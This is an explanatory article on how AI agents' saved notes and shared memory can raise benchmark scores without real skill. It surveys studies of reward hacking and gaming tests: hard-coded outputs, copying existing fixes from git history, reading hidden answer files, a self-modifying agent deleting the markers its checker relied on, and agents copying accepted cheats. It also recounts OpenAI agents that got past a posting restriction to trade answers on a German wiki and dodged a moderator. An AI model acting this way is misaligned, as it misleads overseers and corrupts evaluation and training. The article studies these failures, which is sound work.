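# Agent notes that make later tasks easier to score rather than easier to do

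## How agents keep notes and how their work is scored

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's prompt for the next choice. The model can use only what it learned in training and what is in the prompt, and the prompt disappears when the session ends. Many developers therefore let their agents save notes. A note (or memory entry) is text or a file that an agent writes in one session and that can be read in a later one.

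Most notes are meant to help a later session do its work, for example by recording where a file is or which command builds the project. Others only help it score well. If an agent writes down the answers to a test, later agents can pass the test more easily without being any better at the subject. Developers use scores to compare agents and to train them, so such notes can distort both the comparisons and the training.

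### A note from writing to use

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, lists five agents that carry nothing from one task to the next, including SWE-agent and OpenHands. In two others, Cline and Gemini CLI, the model writes its own lasting instructions.

*Repository memory*, a set of slides from a UT Austin course on programming with agents, shows why agents need notes. An agent had to repair a build file that failed on students' Windows machines. The file found the project's root folder with a git command, which on those machines prints a path that Windows Python cannot resolve. The repair took forty minutes, including one wrong attempt and one revert. Two days later, an agent in a new session, starting from an empty prompt, wrote the same faulty line into the same repository. The repository now contains a short note with a trigger (computing the root folder),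 an action (walk up the folder tree instead) and a consequence (the git command fails for every student on Windows).

An agent with write access to a memory store, the place where notes persist, can leave such a note itself. With the tool described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model sends a command such as "create", with a file path and some text, and the developer's application saves the file. Other commands let the model view, edit, rename and delete files. Anthropic's interface also adds an instruction to the prompt to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to record progress, because the context might vanish at any moment. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a background process turns conversations into memory files after they have been idle for a while, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. The agent therefore doesn't have to decide to write anything, though users have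 to switch the feature on.

Later sessions receive notes either automatically or by opening the file that contains them. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of a file called MEMORY.md at the start of every session and opens other files only on demand. A warning about Windows paths near the top of MEMORY.md therefore reaches every session, including those that never touch a path, while the same warning in a separate debugging file reaches only sessions that open that file. The note becomes text in the prompt of a later instance, meaning a fresh run of the model with no other trace of the earlier work. Anthropic describes such text as context, not enforced configuration, so the instance may ignore it, but often it does not. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared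 fresh sessions with and without notes and found large changes in behaviour.

Besides notes, agents leave patches, intermediate results and tool outputs. *Memorix* (2026) counts these as memory too, since later sessions often re-read them, and an old patch can carry an answer just as well as a deliberate note can. The agent that reads a memory also need not be the writer's direct successor. In Claude Tag, an Anthropic assistant that works in a team's channels, the whole workspace shares memory from public channels, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*. That makes it a shared store that several agents can read and write.

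### Episodes, graders and scores

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the first prompt to the score. The grader is whatever produces that score, such as a test suite, a check against a reference answer, or a second language model working from a list of criteria. True success, which is separate from the score, means that the agent did the task as intended. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked". Success depends on whether the database holds a reservation, which a grader that read only the message could not check.

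Graders sometimes accept wrong answers and sometimes reject correct ones. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher then found unclear task descriptions, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a check that marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive program around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

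Scores that are too high are the more familiar problem. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that combine the same features. The hidden tests check only what the specification requires. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the hidden ones; for Claude Code the difference was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a lookup table of the visible test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference reward hacking, which seems too broad, since some of it must come from agents that tried to make the features work together and failed.

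Reward hacking usually means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model runs through many episodes and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. The algorithm has access only to the score, not to whether the model truly succeeded. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a case from such training in which coding models searched a project's version history for the existing fix and copied it, until the developers removed the history. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes the general pattern as agents finding weak points in the task setup, the scoring program or the parsing of results while they pursue the task.

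Without a memory store, a trick like this is lost when the episode ends unless training makes it a habit. An agent can pass it to the next instance immediately by writing a note, with no change to the weights. Whether training also encourages agents to write such notes depends partly on whether later scores count towards the writer's reward.

### Two changes that a note can make

The difference between the helpful notes and the others can be put as two measurements. Take a note, run a set of later episodes with it in the prompt, and run the same episodes without it. Then compute:

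- **Change in score** = average score with the note − average score without it.
- **Change in true success** = share of new tasks of the same kind that the agent really completes with the note − the share it completes without it, according to a judge independent of the grader.

A skill note raises both the score and true success, while a score-only note raises the score but leaves true success unchanged or lowers it. In a hypothetical example, the grader passes 60 of 100 tasks without notes, and a careful reviewer accepts 58. If a note about Windows paths raises these counts to 70 and 68, it is a skill note. If another note raises the grader's count to 85 but the reviewer still accepts only 58, it is score-only.

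Researchers already measure memory in roughly this way. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), agents wrote notes during 100 training tasks and then attempted 50 new tasks, during which they could read notes but not write them. They solved 39 of the 50 without memory and 47 to 49 with it, depending on how the system chose which notes to keep. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that lessons from failures on sixteen tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by nine to seventeen points. The gain appeared only where the unseen tasks still contained the kind of failure the lessons fixed, as one would expect of real skill. For a clean comparison, only the notes should carry over from the earlier session to the later one. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) ensures this by withholding the first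 conversation from the follow-up session, leaving only the saved files.

The definition requires both new tasks and an independent judge because each exposes notes that the other can miss. New tasks expose a stored answer, which is useless when the correct answer is different. But a note about a weakness in the grader still works on new tasks if the same grader marks them. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) comes close to this definition by rating each lesson on how much it changes results on tasks with the same underlying pattern but different surface details. However, an automatic verifier scores those results, so a lesson about the verifier's quirks could be rated very highly.

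The definition doesn't depend on intent, so an agent can write a score-only note in good faith, believing that it has recorded a useful fact. The definition also fits single entries better than whole files, since one MEMORY.md may hold a dozen skill notes and one stored answer. Measuring the effect of a single entry takes a lot of work, though. Solving 39 of 50 tasks without memory is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 65% to 87%, and that range is too wide to detect a small effect from one entry.

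### Four kinds of score-only note

The notes in this table are inventions.

| Kind | Example | Why the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | "Task 14: the answer is 3,482." | The next instance copies the number and solves nothing. |
| Grader quirk | "The judge passes any report with a section headed 'Verification'." | Reports pass on the heading, whether or not anyone verified anything. |
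| Test-specific workaround | "test_export fails on the date field. Return 1 January 2024 and it passes." | One test passes while the export stays broken. |
| Lowered standard | "Three checks out of five is fine here. Mark the task complete." | The next instance stops early and reports success. |

These kinds of notes differ mainly in how many later tasks they can affect. A stored answer raises the score only when the same question returns, and a workaround only when the same test does. A grader quirk is a regularity of the grader that lets work pass for reasons unrelated to the task, so a note about one can raise the score on every task that this grader marks. A lowered standard changes what the later instance aims for, and it raises the score only where the agent has some influence over the scoring, for example because it writes its own tests or because the grader trusts its report. Elsewhere,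 such a note may lead to worse work and a lower score. The kinds also overlap, since a workaround that returns a fixed date closely resembles a stored answer.

### Three borderline notes

The note "Run the tests with the project's own script" is ordinary knowledge of the environment, though it could look like advice on passing because a grader may well run the same tests. An agent that runs the tests properly sees its real mistakes and can fix them, which makes it more likely to actually succeed at any new task in that project. Anthropic lists build commands among the things that Claude Code records for itself, and gives "Run `npm test` before committing" as an example of a clear instruction. The note would count as advice on passing if the script skipped the failing tests and the note recommended it for that reason.

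Whether the note "The checker wants two decimals" is a skill note depends on where the rule comes from. If the task description asks for two decimals, or the user's accounting software accepts nothing else, the format is part of the task and the note is a skill note. If the description doesn't specify a format and the grader rejects correct answers that don't have two decimals, the note raises the score without changing the quality of the answers. That makes it score-only by the definition, although it does no harm and even makes the score more accurate, as a note about giving all the decimals would have done on CORE-Bench. Anthropic advises developers to make everything the grader checks clear from the task description, which would make the note unnecessary. But rounding can hide errors. If the right answer is 0.004 and the agent has computed 0.001, both round to 0.00, and the note then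 exploits a grader quirk.

An agent's instructions can conflict with how its work is graded. Anthropic recounts that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that several of its tasks told agents to reach a stated threshold while the grading required them to exceed it. A note saying "Always go past the stated threshold" would have raised scores on those tasks, but it would also have taught later instances to disregard the instructions as written.

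A help-desk agent might save the correct answer to a question that customers keep asking. This note is a stored answer, and storing it is what a help desk's memory is for, because customers want the right answer and do not care whether the agent worked it out again. In the worked example in Anthropic's documentation, the model consults saved guidelines before it replies to a customer's ticket, and a file of refund policies is stored beside them.

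### The same text in use and in a test

Suppose that 40 of every 100 tickets are about whether a late parcel earns a refund. Without notes, the agent gets 20 of those 40 right and 45 of the other 60, for a total of 65. With the answer stored in a note, it gets all 40 right, and the total rises to 85. Next month's tickets will contain the same question in about the same proportion, so score and true success both rise by 20 points. This makes it a skill note, at least until the refund policy changes. After that, the note leads to wrong answers, and a later instance of the agent cannot tell from the text alone that it is out of date.

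Now suppose a developer uses 100 of those tickets to test whether the agent can work out answers from the company's policy documents, and runs the test twice without clearing the memory store. The agent scores 65 on the first run and 85 on the second, but does no better on tickets with questions it has never met. The note's text is unchanged, but it is now a score-only note, because in this test "new tasks of the same kind" means unfamiliar questions and success means working out the answer.

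*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes this complaint about memory benchmarks in general, arguing that a system can score almost perfectly on recall by storing and retrieving information better, without having learned anything. The complaint is fair when a benchmark claims to measure learning, but it has little force against a help desk. Anthropic met the same ambiguity in some of its internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history left by earlier attempts. In everyday use, an agent that reads a project's history before changing the code is being careful, as a programmer would be. For tests, Anthropic advises starting every attempt from a clean environment.

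## Notes that store answers

An answer stored in an agent's notes can raise the score when the same question comes up again, unless a developer clears the memory store between attempts. The question can also be slightly different, as long as the old answer still passes. For this to happen, the later instance must recognise the repeat and the grader must check nothing but the result.

### From writing to copying

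Suppose an agent spends ten minutes finding the share of American adults who smoked in 1990 and saves the figure in a note. For the note to be useful later, it must also contain the question, or enough of it for another instance to match. A label such as "Task 14" works only if nobody renumbers the tasks.

The later instance then has to find the note. If the notes are in a short file that loads automatically, it only needs to notice the relevant line, but it has to search a larger store. Many systems turn each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetch the notes whose vectors are closest to that of the new question. This easily finds reworded versions of the same question, but it also finds similar questions with different answers. For example, a question about smoking in 1991 is almost identical to the one about 1990.

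Finally, a stored answer raises the score only if the later agent trusts the note enough to copy it and the grader accepts the copy. A grader that only compares the figure with a reference answer can't detect where the figure came from. Requiring a source as well makes copying only slightly harder, since the first agent could have saved the source too.

A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

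**Gain in score** = r × u × (a − p)

Here r is the share of later tasks that repeat an old one, and u is the share of those repeats on which the instance finds the note and copies its answer. The grader accepts a share a of the copied answers, and p is the share of the same tasks that the instance would have passed without the note. If 30 of 100 tasks are repeats, the instance copies on 90% of them, the grader accepts 90% of the copies, and the instance would otherwise have passed half, the note adds about 11 passes. If the instance also copies old answers on ten tasks that resemble old ones but need different answers, it fails five that it would otherwise have passed, and the gain falls to about six.

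Stored answers therefore matter most on hard tasks, where p is low, and a tight time limit can make an easy task hard. The formula leaves out the effort of writing the note. How often tasks must repeat for the note to be worth that effort depends on whether training credits the agent that wrote it with later scores.

Some agents are designed to repeat the same task. In Reflexion, which Shinn, Cassano and colleagues published in 2023, an agent receives feedback on an attempt, writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again. Even a note that only rules out one wrong answer helps with the next attempt, so a better second attempt is weak evidence that the agent will do better on new tasks.

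### How closely agents follow old outputs

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much agents reproduce what they find in memory. They ran three agents through sequences of tasks. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records (2,392 tasks), one planned a car's path over the next few seconds (2,000) and one identified the type of attack in network traffic (1,200). Each agent's memory started with 100 or 180 examples. Before each task, the system fetched one to four past tasks with similar inputs, along with their stored outputs. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

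For each task, Xiong and colleagues compared the new input with the fetched input and the new output with the fetched output. For the health-records agent, they measured input similarity by how close the questions' vectors were, and output similarity with a program that detects plagiarised code. Input similarity correlated with output similarity for all three agents. They call this experience-following, and they also found it in the driving task with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

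The correlation does not by itself prove copying, because similar questions tend to have similar right answers, so even an agent with no memory would give them similar outputs. The curves also plot running averages, which could rise together because the memory is growing. A second experiment, on the driving agent, is more convincing. The researchers fetched the same past tasks as before but replaced the agent's own stored paths with the correct ones. Performance changed at once, and since only the stored outputs differed, they must have influenced the new ones. When the researchers instead added random errors to the starting examples, performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

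They also varied which finished tasks entered the memory. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent got right.

| Finished tasks added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

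Adding everything to memory gave the worst results in every column, though the difference is negligible for network attacks. An agent that follows its memory also repeats its old mistakes, and when it saves the new output, it can copy those mistakes again in the next task.

The gains in the bottom row came mostly from adapting code from similar questions, which is a real skill, rather than from stored answers in the narrow sense, because Xiong and colleagues removed duplicate questions from the health-records data. But an agent that follows a similar example this closely will probably follow an identical one too, which would make a stored answer effective.

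The judge also affects which records survive. In another experiment, the system deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results. Deletion raised the health-records agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% when results were checked against correct answers. It lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model was the judge, apparently because it removed good examples. The health-records check only looked for the correct answer somewhere in the agent's response, so a filter based on it keeps any record that leads to the right answer, whether the agent worked out that answer or copied it.

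### A stored answer and a stored solver

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Given 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). A note containing that solution is useful only if the same four numbers come up again, whereas a method for finding solutions is useful in every game.

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 of these puzzles in sequence. The model could keep and revise a memory, but nobody told it whether its answers were right. Early on, it wrote and saved a Python program that tries the numbers in different orders with different operations, and it reused roughly the same code from then on. Brute force works well here because four numbers allow at most 24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways of placing the brackets, or 7,680 expressions.

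GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt and 99% with the most successful version of the memory. In a control run with the same instructions, including those for writing and running Python, but an empty memory, it solved 19%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from saving the program, not from being allowed to write one. When the system instead pasted the most similar earlier puzzles and GPT-4o's exact outputs into the prompt, the score was 6%.

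The saved program is a skill note because it works on numbers the agent has not seen before. The control run also allowed Python, so the test did not measure mental arithmetic, and the program can't be faulted for replacing it.

Pasting in old outputs sometimes helps. In another of the tests, the model had to fill in the missing operators in equations such as 1 ? 2 ? 3 = 6. GPT-4o got 88% right with an empty memory and 100% with earlier outputs pasted in, probably because some of those outputs contained code that also worked on the next equation. Whether an old output helps with new tasks thus depends on how much of the method it contains along with the answer.

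The model must also find a method worth saving. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same kind of memory but kept doing the arithmetic by hand in the Game of 24, and improved only from 12% to 14%.

### Lessons that fit only the repeats

Many memory systems ask the model to turn its past work into general lessons and to keep rewriting them as it gains experience. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this process can turn skill into stored answers. They used puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In one experiment, the model updated its memory over many rounds of puzzles that all required the same strategy. Its performance stayed stable on exact repeats of those puzzles but collapsed on simple variations.

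Such a memory works like a stored answer even if it reads like general advice. A developer who read it or tested it on the old puzzles could easily mistake it for skill.

The published example of this is less clear than the result. Zhang's web page about the same research, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, compares two versions of an entry for a puzzle in which the solver must recolour the largest object. The first version mentions a measure, "e.g., max size". The version from round 50 refers only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute". Zhang presents this as overfitting, meaning too close a fit to the examples already seen, but the later entry is vaguer than the earlier one, and nobody could solve even the original puzzle from it. The example seems to better illustrate how rewriting loses detail.

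Rewriting a memory can also make it less useful when the same task comes up again. Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory and gave it the correct solutions to turn into lessons. After repeated updates to its memory, it solved about 54% of the same puzzles. Choosing puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the drop, because it may have solved some of them by luck. Ten further runs on a set of 33 puzzles give a fairer comparison. The model averaged 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates, even though it had been given the answers.

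The researchers found that models often merge lessons from different kinds of puzzle into one entry. This may explain why they did worse on exact repeats here but not in the experiment with a single strategy.

Keeping the solved examples in their original form worked better than keeping only lessons written from them. On 50 unseen puzzles of familiar kinds, agents with only the raw examples did at least as well as agents that could also write lessons, and agents with only the lessons did no better than agents with an empty memory. So a full solution to an old task can be a skill note if the model can extract the method from it.

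### Answers on a German wiki

In all these experiments, the researchers provided the memory. In the spring of 2026, however, a large group of agents used public websites as a shared store. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents' set-up let them read the web and was meant to stop them from posting, but they found a way.

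Each agent had to look up facts in a series of rounds, usually five. In one example, the agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds to answer the opening question, then a break of 43 minutes and 30 seconds to search and prepare without knowing the next question. It then had 65 seconds to answer the follow-up, which changed some part of the earlier question. The agent didn't necessarily know which part would change. After a question about tobacco use in the United States in 1990, for example, it might have to prepare for another year or another country. Von Arx and colleagues suggest that the designers wanted to make agents use the break to collect material that might be relevant.

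Many agents received questions that other agents had already answered. An agent that found the answer on the wiki could copy it within the 65 seconds. Knowing only the question in advance was also a great help, because the agent could spend the whole break working on it. The agents were therefore very interested in finding out their next questions.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the agents' first test edits to 11 May, on another wiki. On 24 May agents began to leave lists of links on DSEWiki, and on 2 June a human moderator cleaned some of them up. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week, roughly three quarters of their total on DSEWiki. They now asked each other for answers and pooled their results. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical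 order and made backup copies with names that began with "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July. In total, the agents used more than 3,700 different names.

Some of what the agents posted was not a stored answer. A link to a good source of statistics can help with a question nobody has asked yet, so it is a skill note unless the task is meant to test whether agents can find sources themselves. One agent posted parts of a large dataset on American colleges across several pages. That is harder to classify, because such a dataset contains the answers to many possible questions, but the reader still has to find the right one.

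The wiki's public records contain the text of most posts, their times and the internet addresses they came from. They show beyond reasonable doubt that agents requested answers and supplied them. Requests from OpenAI's page-fetching tool usually followed within minutes of an edit, which is good evidence that the company's models read the pages, though some of those requests may have come from agents checking their own posts. The records don't include the agents' private reasoning or their scores, so Von Arx and colleagues' conclusion that agents used each other's work to cheat is an inference. It is plausible, given how many agents asked for answers, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often copying succeeded or how much it raised scores.

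Von Arx and colleagues also had to infer who was running the agents. They relied on the names, the scale of the activity and the fact that 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. Its statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full, described the case as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". The company said it had regarded the behaviour as misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) similar to cases it had already made public. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases and promised a framework.

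It is less certain when OpenAI found out. Visitors from addresses registered to the company first appeared on the wiki on 21 June, a day before the posting stopped. Von Arx and colleagues conclude that employees probably discovered the agents and intervened. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known or when. The company denied a claim by Reuters' sources that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

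The activity may have been wider than the original report suggested. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers have found likely agent posts on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most finds consist of a handful of posts, and the volunteers have not yet linked most of the new sites to any company.

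It is also unclear whether the tasks were part of training or of an evaluation. Von Arx and colleagues say they do not know. Nolan calls the tasks evaluations, while Willison writes of a benchmark but also of models in training. Neither gives evidence to settle this, and OpenAI did not address it in the statement. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI has since disclosed that models exchanged requests and answers across separate training samples on its internal package server. However, Von Arx and colleagues think the wiki agents were probably a different group.

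The difference matters because if agents that looked for answers on the wiki scored higher, training would make later agents more likely to look there, while an evaluation would not. Willison suggests this may be how so many agents came to use the same obscure site, and he would like OpenAI to confirm or deny it. Models' general knowledge could explain the choice of wiki software, but not why so many agents settled on one German wiki. When the investigators asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, which kinds of old website agents might use in this way, it suggested the same software.

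## Notes about the grader and workarounds for particular tests

Developers often write new questions but keep the old grader, so a note about how the grader works can stay useful long after stored answers stop being useful.

### From a lucky pass to a standing procedure

Suppose an agent converts old spreadsheets to a new format. The grader compares each converted file with a correct copy, row by row, and stops at the end of the shorter file. On one spreadsheet, the agent's program crashes after writing only the column headings. The headings match, so the file passes. The agent saves a note: "If the converter crashes, submit the headings alone. This passes." When the next instance of the agent has a crash, it follows the note instead of looking for the bug. It passes too and adds its success to the note, so a third instance finds a procedure that has already worked twice.

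The agent needs some evidence that it passed, such as a score, a customer's rating or tests it can run itself. Even then it may credit the wrong action and record a false belief about the grader.

When agents share notes, only one of them has to discover an exploit for later agents to be able to use it. Britain's AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, gave five models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and did not prompt them to cheat. They tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Suppose each of 20 agents has a 10% chance of finding a certain exploit. Without shared notes, about two of them would benefit. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and with shared notes every agent after the first discovery could use it. AISI's figures cover many kinds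 of attempts, successful or not, so they are only a rough guide to how often agents discover any one exploit.

The lesson an agent records may look innocent. The models in AISI's tests described their own behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, and often presented it as permitted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a similar finding by a researcher named Thaman that 72% of reward hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale, and that models often framed exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A developer who searches a memory store for words like "cheat" would probably miss a note that presents an exploit as legitimate.

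An exploit can also recur without any notes. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover them, especially on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's version history for the fix, then the files where git stores its data, and then the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. If so, the habit is in the weights, and measuring how much a note adds requires comparing runs with and without it.

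### One test or every task

The formula for stored answers in the previous section also works here if r is the share of later tasks on which the note helps. Suppose an agent passes 60% of 200 coding tasks without notes. It follows a relevant note half the time, and when it does, it passes 95% of the time. On average, a workaround that helps with one task adds 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.175 passes, while a note about a grader quirk that helps with all 200 adds 35.

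A note about a grader quirk also builds a record of success faster than a workaround for a particular test. Some memory systems keep the entries that have led to good results and delete the others. The note about the quirk has another chance to succeed on every task under the same grader, while the workaround can help only when its test comes up again, and the system may delete it before then. But if a developer repairs the grader, the note about the quirk becomes useless for all those tasks at once.

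Workarounds for single tests are common in coding. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a set of programming problems on which agents can easily cheat, for example by hard-coding the expected output for each test input. Those hard-coded values are useless on any other problem. Both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code did some explicit reward hacking on *EvilGenie*.

A weakness can also affect a whole benchmark. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks taken from real projects. In 63% of the successful runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. After Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Restricting the internet can also cut off ordinary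 documentation, which may explain part of the drop. The weakness is in the environment, but retrieved fixes count because the grader accepts any patch that passes. One line in a memory file about where to find the fixes would apply to every task whose version history is still open.

Rewriting a workaround in general terms can turn it into a note about a quirk of the grader. For example, "Return 1 January 2024 and test_export passes" is about one test, but rewritten as "The tests check fixed values, so return those values", it applies wherever the grader uses such tests. A memory system that automatically turns experience into general lessons could make this change without anyone intending it. It could equally well generalise from a legitimate fix for a faulty test.

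### Ten games of Wordle

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested what models do after a first exploit. They used Wordle, in which the player has a limited number of guesses to find a secret five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The model also had access to a simulated file system, where the researchers had hidden a file containing the secret word. The prompt did not forbid reading it. The software recorded a hack whenever the model opened that file, so no person or other model had to judge what had happened.

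Each trajectory was ten games in a row, with all earlier games still in the model's context. The researchers ran 20 trajectories, or 200 games, with each of GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in this set-up.

The first hack often came only after several games, some won and some lost. Once a model had hacked, it almost certainly did so again, and its hack rate from then on was substantially higher than the rate across all games. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive". A simpler explanation is that the model no longer had to search, because it could reuse the file's location in a new game, though not the old secret word. In one reasoning excerpt, Gemini noted that the file had worked in the previous game and considered trying it again.

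The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the first hack. A trajectory with one hack is more likely to come from a model or run that was already inclined to hack, and this alone would raise the hacking rate in its later games. A cleaner experiment would insert a hack into the history of a model that had not hacked.

The models also did not choose what to carry forward. An agent that has to write a note might not mention the answer file, and a new instance that reads about the file might decline to open it. The experiment therefore shows how an exploit persists in one long context, which is only the last step of the process in the spreadsheet example.

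Another of the group's experiments is in some ways closer to giving a model a note. It varied how hard the answer file was to find, with 30 trajectories for each model at each of six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the next, the model had to list the contents of its starting folder to find the file. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and buried among many others. Qwen and Kimi hacked in every trajectory at the easiest level and in none at the other five, where they did not find the file on their own. A note from an earlier agent could also give the file's location. However, a model may take a location in the developer's prompt as permission to open the file, and it might trust another agent's note less.

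Exploits seem most likely to turn up on hard tasks. In separate single-game trials, most models hacked more often as the researchers made the games harder, for example by cutting the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two. An exploit found on a hard task is then also in the notes the agent uses for easy tasks. Explicit instructions to play fair reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

### Refunds and high ratings

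In ordinary use, the grader may be a customer who rates the agent. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested seven leading models on 40 cases they wrote, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent had a memory of past actions and the feedback that followed them, and had to handle a new request.

In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. One Gemini-based medical agent only reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Gemini was the most susceptible of the seven models and GPT-5 the least. Without the memory, the models never behaved this way.

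The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. They also ran a simulation in which the memory built up naturally. A customer-service agent using Qwen2.5-72B went through 100 rounds with simulated users, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. With only ten requests per check, the change may look more abrupt than it was, but the logs make the explanation believable.

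The memory system in these experiments stored past episodes and their outcomes, not advice, and the agent inferred the rule about refunds from those examples. A developer who read the entries one at a time would therefore find only accurate records. Pan, Jones and colleagues described a similar feedback loop in 2024, which they called in-context reward hacking. In their example, an agent that kept revising its social media posts for more engagement also made them more toxic, with no change to the model's weights.

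Shao and colleagues added a warning that the memories were for reference only and that the agent had to decide independently. This cut the share of bad decisions from 71.8% to 51.4%. The agents could evidently disregard their memories to some extent, but the warning was often not enough.

An exploit can also survive in an agent's own program, so later versions inherit it without having to read or trust a note. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that makes modified copies of itself and builds further versions from them. The researchers wanted to stop it from falsely claiming to have used tools. Their checker relied on markers that the agent's program printed when it used a tool. One version reportedly received a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, which left the checker unable to detect false claims. Any copy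 of that version would also lack that code.

### Cheats in other agents' code

Agents that share a project can find each other's exploits in the code as well as in notes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School preprint, reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade treating test inputs specially and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. Agents that cheated typically returned the wrong value for that one input.

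In some experiments the agents worked in teams. Each agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted for the same problem in the previous round. The file labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The gap between these two figures probably overstates the effect. The teams produced their own records, so those without a cheat may have been working on problems where few agents were tempted to cheat. In a later experiment Vaid planted the records instead, and the effect was still large. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, up from 44%. GPT-4.1 went from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the least affected of the three, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted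 cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

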